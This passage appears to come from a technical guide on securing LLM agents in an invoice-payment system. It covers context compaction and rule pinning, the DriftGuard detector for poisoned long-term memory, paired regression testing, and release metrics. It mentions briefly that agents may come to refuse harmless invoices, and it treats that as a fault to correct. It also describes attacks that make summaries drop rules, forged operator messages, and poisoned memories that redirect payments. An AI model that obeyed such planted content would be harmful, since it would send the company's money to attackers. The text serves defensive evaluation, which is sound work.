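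Operators can't yet reliably choose a safe moment to compact an agent's context. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) compared replays with and without compaction at the same point and found that the agent's earlier actions only modestly predicted harm from compaction.

An easier approach is to keep the rules out of the summary. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. "Pinning", which inserts the original rule again after every compaction, reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's rules in a separate list, which kept over 90% of them. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, compliance rose from about 54%, barely above chance,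 to between 93% and 96%.

Attackers can exploit compaction as well, by placing text in a document that makes the summary omit a rule. Chen's two simple attacks caused no more violations than ordinary compaction, averaged over seven models. Attacks tailored to each of three models were much more effective, with violation rates of 65% to 100% on company rules. Even when the rule was pinned, a forged operator message led to violations in 17% of sessions, or 10% when the pinned rule included a warning against such messages. The safest place for the invoice system's rule about new accounts is the payment tool's code, which can reject any account that isn't on file, regardless of what is in the agent's context.

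### Entries in long-term memory

Rerunning the policy checker with and without the old note "accept without purchase order" would show whether the note causes bad approvals. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from this comparison. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean harm caused by a false or malicious memory, a narrower meaning than change over time.

The method restores the agent's state just before an action and continues from there twice. One run has the original memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten a single entry to remove the suspect instruction but keep the harmless facts. The note might become "In March, a manager accepted one freight bill without a purchase order". Everything else stays the same, including the tools' state and the random seed. The comparison answers four yes-or-no questions:

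| Component | Counts as "yes" when |
|---|---|
| Action change | The next action uses a different tool, different arguments or a different order of calls |
| Attack removal | An attack succeeds with the original entry and fails with the rewritten one |
| Violation removal | The agent breaks a rule with the original entry only |
| Task recovery | The task fails with the original entry and succeeds with the rewritten one |

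Action drift consists of action change, and outcome drift consists of the other three components. Separating the two is useful because a note can change which database the checker searches without changing any payment. Pan and colleagues repeat each pair three times and take the majority answer for each component.

Replaying every memory before every action would be too slow for live use, so the replays serve as training data for a seven-billion-parameter model that predicts the four answers from what is known before the agent acts. If the highest of the four predicted risks exceeds a threshold, another model rewrites the entry. The next table gives the results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna when the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of harmless entries. The last column is calculated with the base-rate formula for alerts.

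| Benchmark | Harmful entries, share of all | Found by DriftGuard | Found by the best LLM judge | DriftGuard alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

DriftGuard clearly beats the judge, but the benchmarks contain far more harmful entries than a company should expect. If one entry in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be real. False alerts matter less when the system rewrites flagged entries automatically than when a person has to check each one, provided that rewriting does little damage.

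As a defence, DriftGuard lowered attack success to between 3% and 6% in all nine combinations of three attacks and three benchmarks. In the most extreme case, attack success fell from 77.4% to 3.3% and task success rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. Both improved because the same poisoned entries were diverting the agent and ruining its task. DriftGuard added a delay of 1.5 seconds per task.

All nine combinations involved poisoned memories, so they don't show how much the rewriting would reduce task success when the memory is clean. The reduction could be considerable, since task success collapsed when Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that nearly every entry was rewritten. They also had to calibrate the threshold separately for each benchmark, with labelled data.

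Testing one entry at a time can also miss causes. If two notes give the attacker's account number, rewriting either one leaves the other in place, so the attack still succeeds and neither note counts as a cause. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture interactions between memories. In the invoice system, the operator could also test all notes about the same supplier as a group.

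### Retesting tasks and attacks together

Because task success and resistance can move separately, the operator should measure both whenever the model, a prompt, a tool or the memory policy changes. For the invoice system, a workable procedure is:

1. Record the version of everything that could affect the result: the model and its settings, each agent's prompt, the tools, the harness, the summariser and the memory policy. Save a copy of the memory itself.
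2. Run the fixed set of invoices and the frozen attack set on the old and the new version, against the dummy bank. Use the saved memory in both.
3. Add some long sessions that trigger compaction, with a rule at the start and a forbidden payment at the end.
4. Store the task results, attack results and version numbers in one record. After a large change, commission new attacks too, because a frozen set ages.

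The old version should be run again because stored results can mislead. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.5 system card that comparison figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from the figures at launch. For compaction, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the raw trace and recording which policy produced each summary. Engineers can then rebuild a summary under a new policy and compare it with the original in paired runs.

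Running 600 paired invoices and 2,300 attacks, the sample sizes from the earlier examples, on both versions would cost about $670 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. That may be too much for a prompt edit that saves a clerk an hour, so the operator could test several small edits as one release and test them individually only if the result gets worse.

If both measures change by more than chance would explain, there are four possible outcomes:

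| Tasks | Resistance | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Release, after checking that no single attack goal, such as redirecting a payment, has become easier |
| Better | Worse | Hold the release, or add a control outside the model, such as a person who confirms new accounts, and test again |
| Worse | Better | Check whether the agents now refuse harmless invoices. If so, narrow the new restriction |
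| Worse | Worse | Return to the old version and look for a common cause, such as a lost rule or a poisoned memory |

Often neither measure will change detectably. This doesn't establish that the versions are equally safe, particularly if the attack set is small. With 100 attempts on each version, a rise in attack success from 2% to 5% would usually go unnoticed.

### One combined score

A single score makes release decisions easier. Managers can rank ten candidate versions, set one threshold and avoid arguing over every result. Suppose the score is the average of task success and the share of attacks that fail, and a new model gives these invented results:

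| Version | Task success | Attack success | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| New | 95% | 5% | 95% |

The score rises although attackers now succeed two and a half times as often. Changing the weights does not remove the problem. With a weight of two thirds on security, the old version scores 95.3% and the new one 95.0%, but a new version with 97% task success would again score higher than the old one. Rath's Agent Stability Index has the same weakness, since good components can offset a very bad one.

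Separate limits prevent this. The operator might require that at most 12% of test invoices fail and at most 3% of attacks succeed. Dividing each rate by its limit and taking the larger result still gives managers one number:

max(failure rate / 12%, attack success rate / 3%)

A version passes if the result is 1 or less. The old version passes at 0.83 and the new one fails at 1.67, so better task results can no longer offset weaker resistance. Pan and colleagues make a similar choice when they flag a memory by its highest predicted risk rather than by a weighted sum. The method assumes that the company can justify its limits and run enough tests to check them. Showing with reasonable confidence that a true rate of 2% is below 3% takes well over 1,000 independent attempts. The limits also ignore the size of a benefit, so a version at 3.1% fails even if it would save the company a large amount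 of money.

An expected-loss estimate does take benefits into account. For N invoices with failure rate e and cost c per failure, and for A attacks with success rate p and loss h per success, the expected loss is

L = N·e·c + A·p·h

Suppose a failed invoice costs €20 and a successful attack €40,000. Over 10,000 invoices, the new version saves €10,000 in failures but adds €1,200 in expected losses per attack, so it is cheaper with fewer than about eight attacks. With one attack, the company would save €8,800 by releasing a version that the separate limits reject.

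The accuracy of the estimate depends on A, which the operator knows least about. The estimate also treats A as fixed, but criminals tend to reuse tricks that work. If the new version attracted 20 attacks where the old one attracted one, expected attack losses would rise from €800 to €40,000, four times the savings. The formula also leaves out harms that have no price, and it treats one loss of €4 million like 100 losses of €40,000, though only the first might bankrupt the company.

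A reasonable compromise is to block releases that exceed any of the separate limits, then use expected loss to choose among the versions that pass. The operator can also use the loss formula to set the limits, by finding the highest attack success rate whose losses the company could afford in a bad year.
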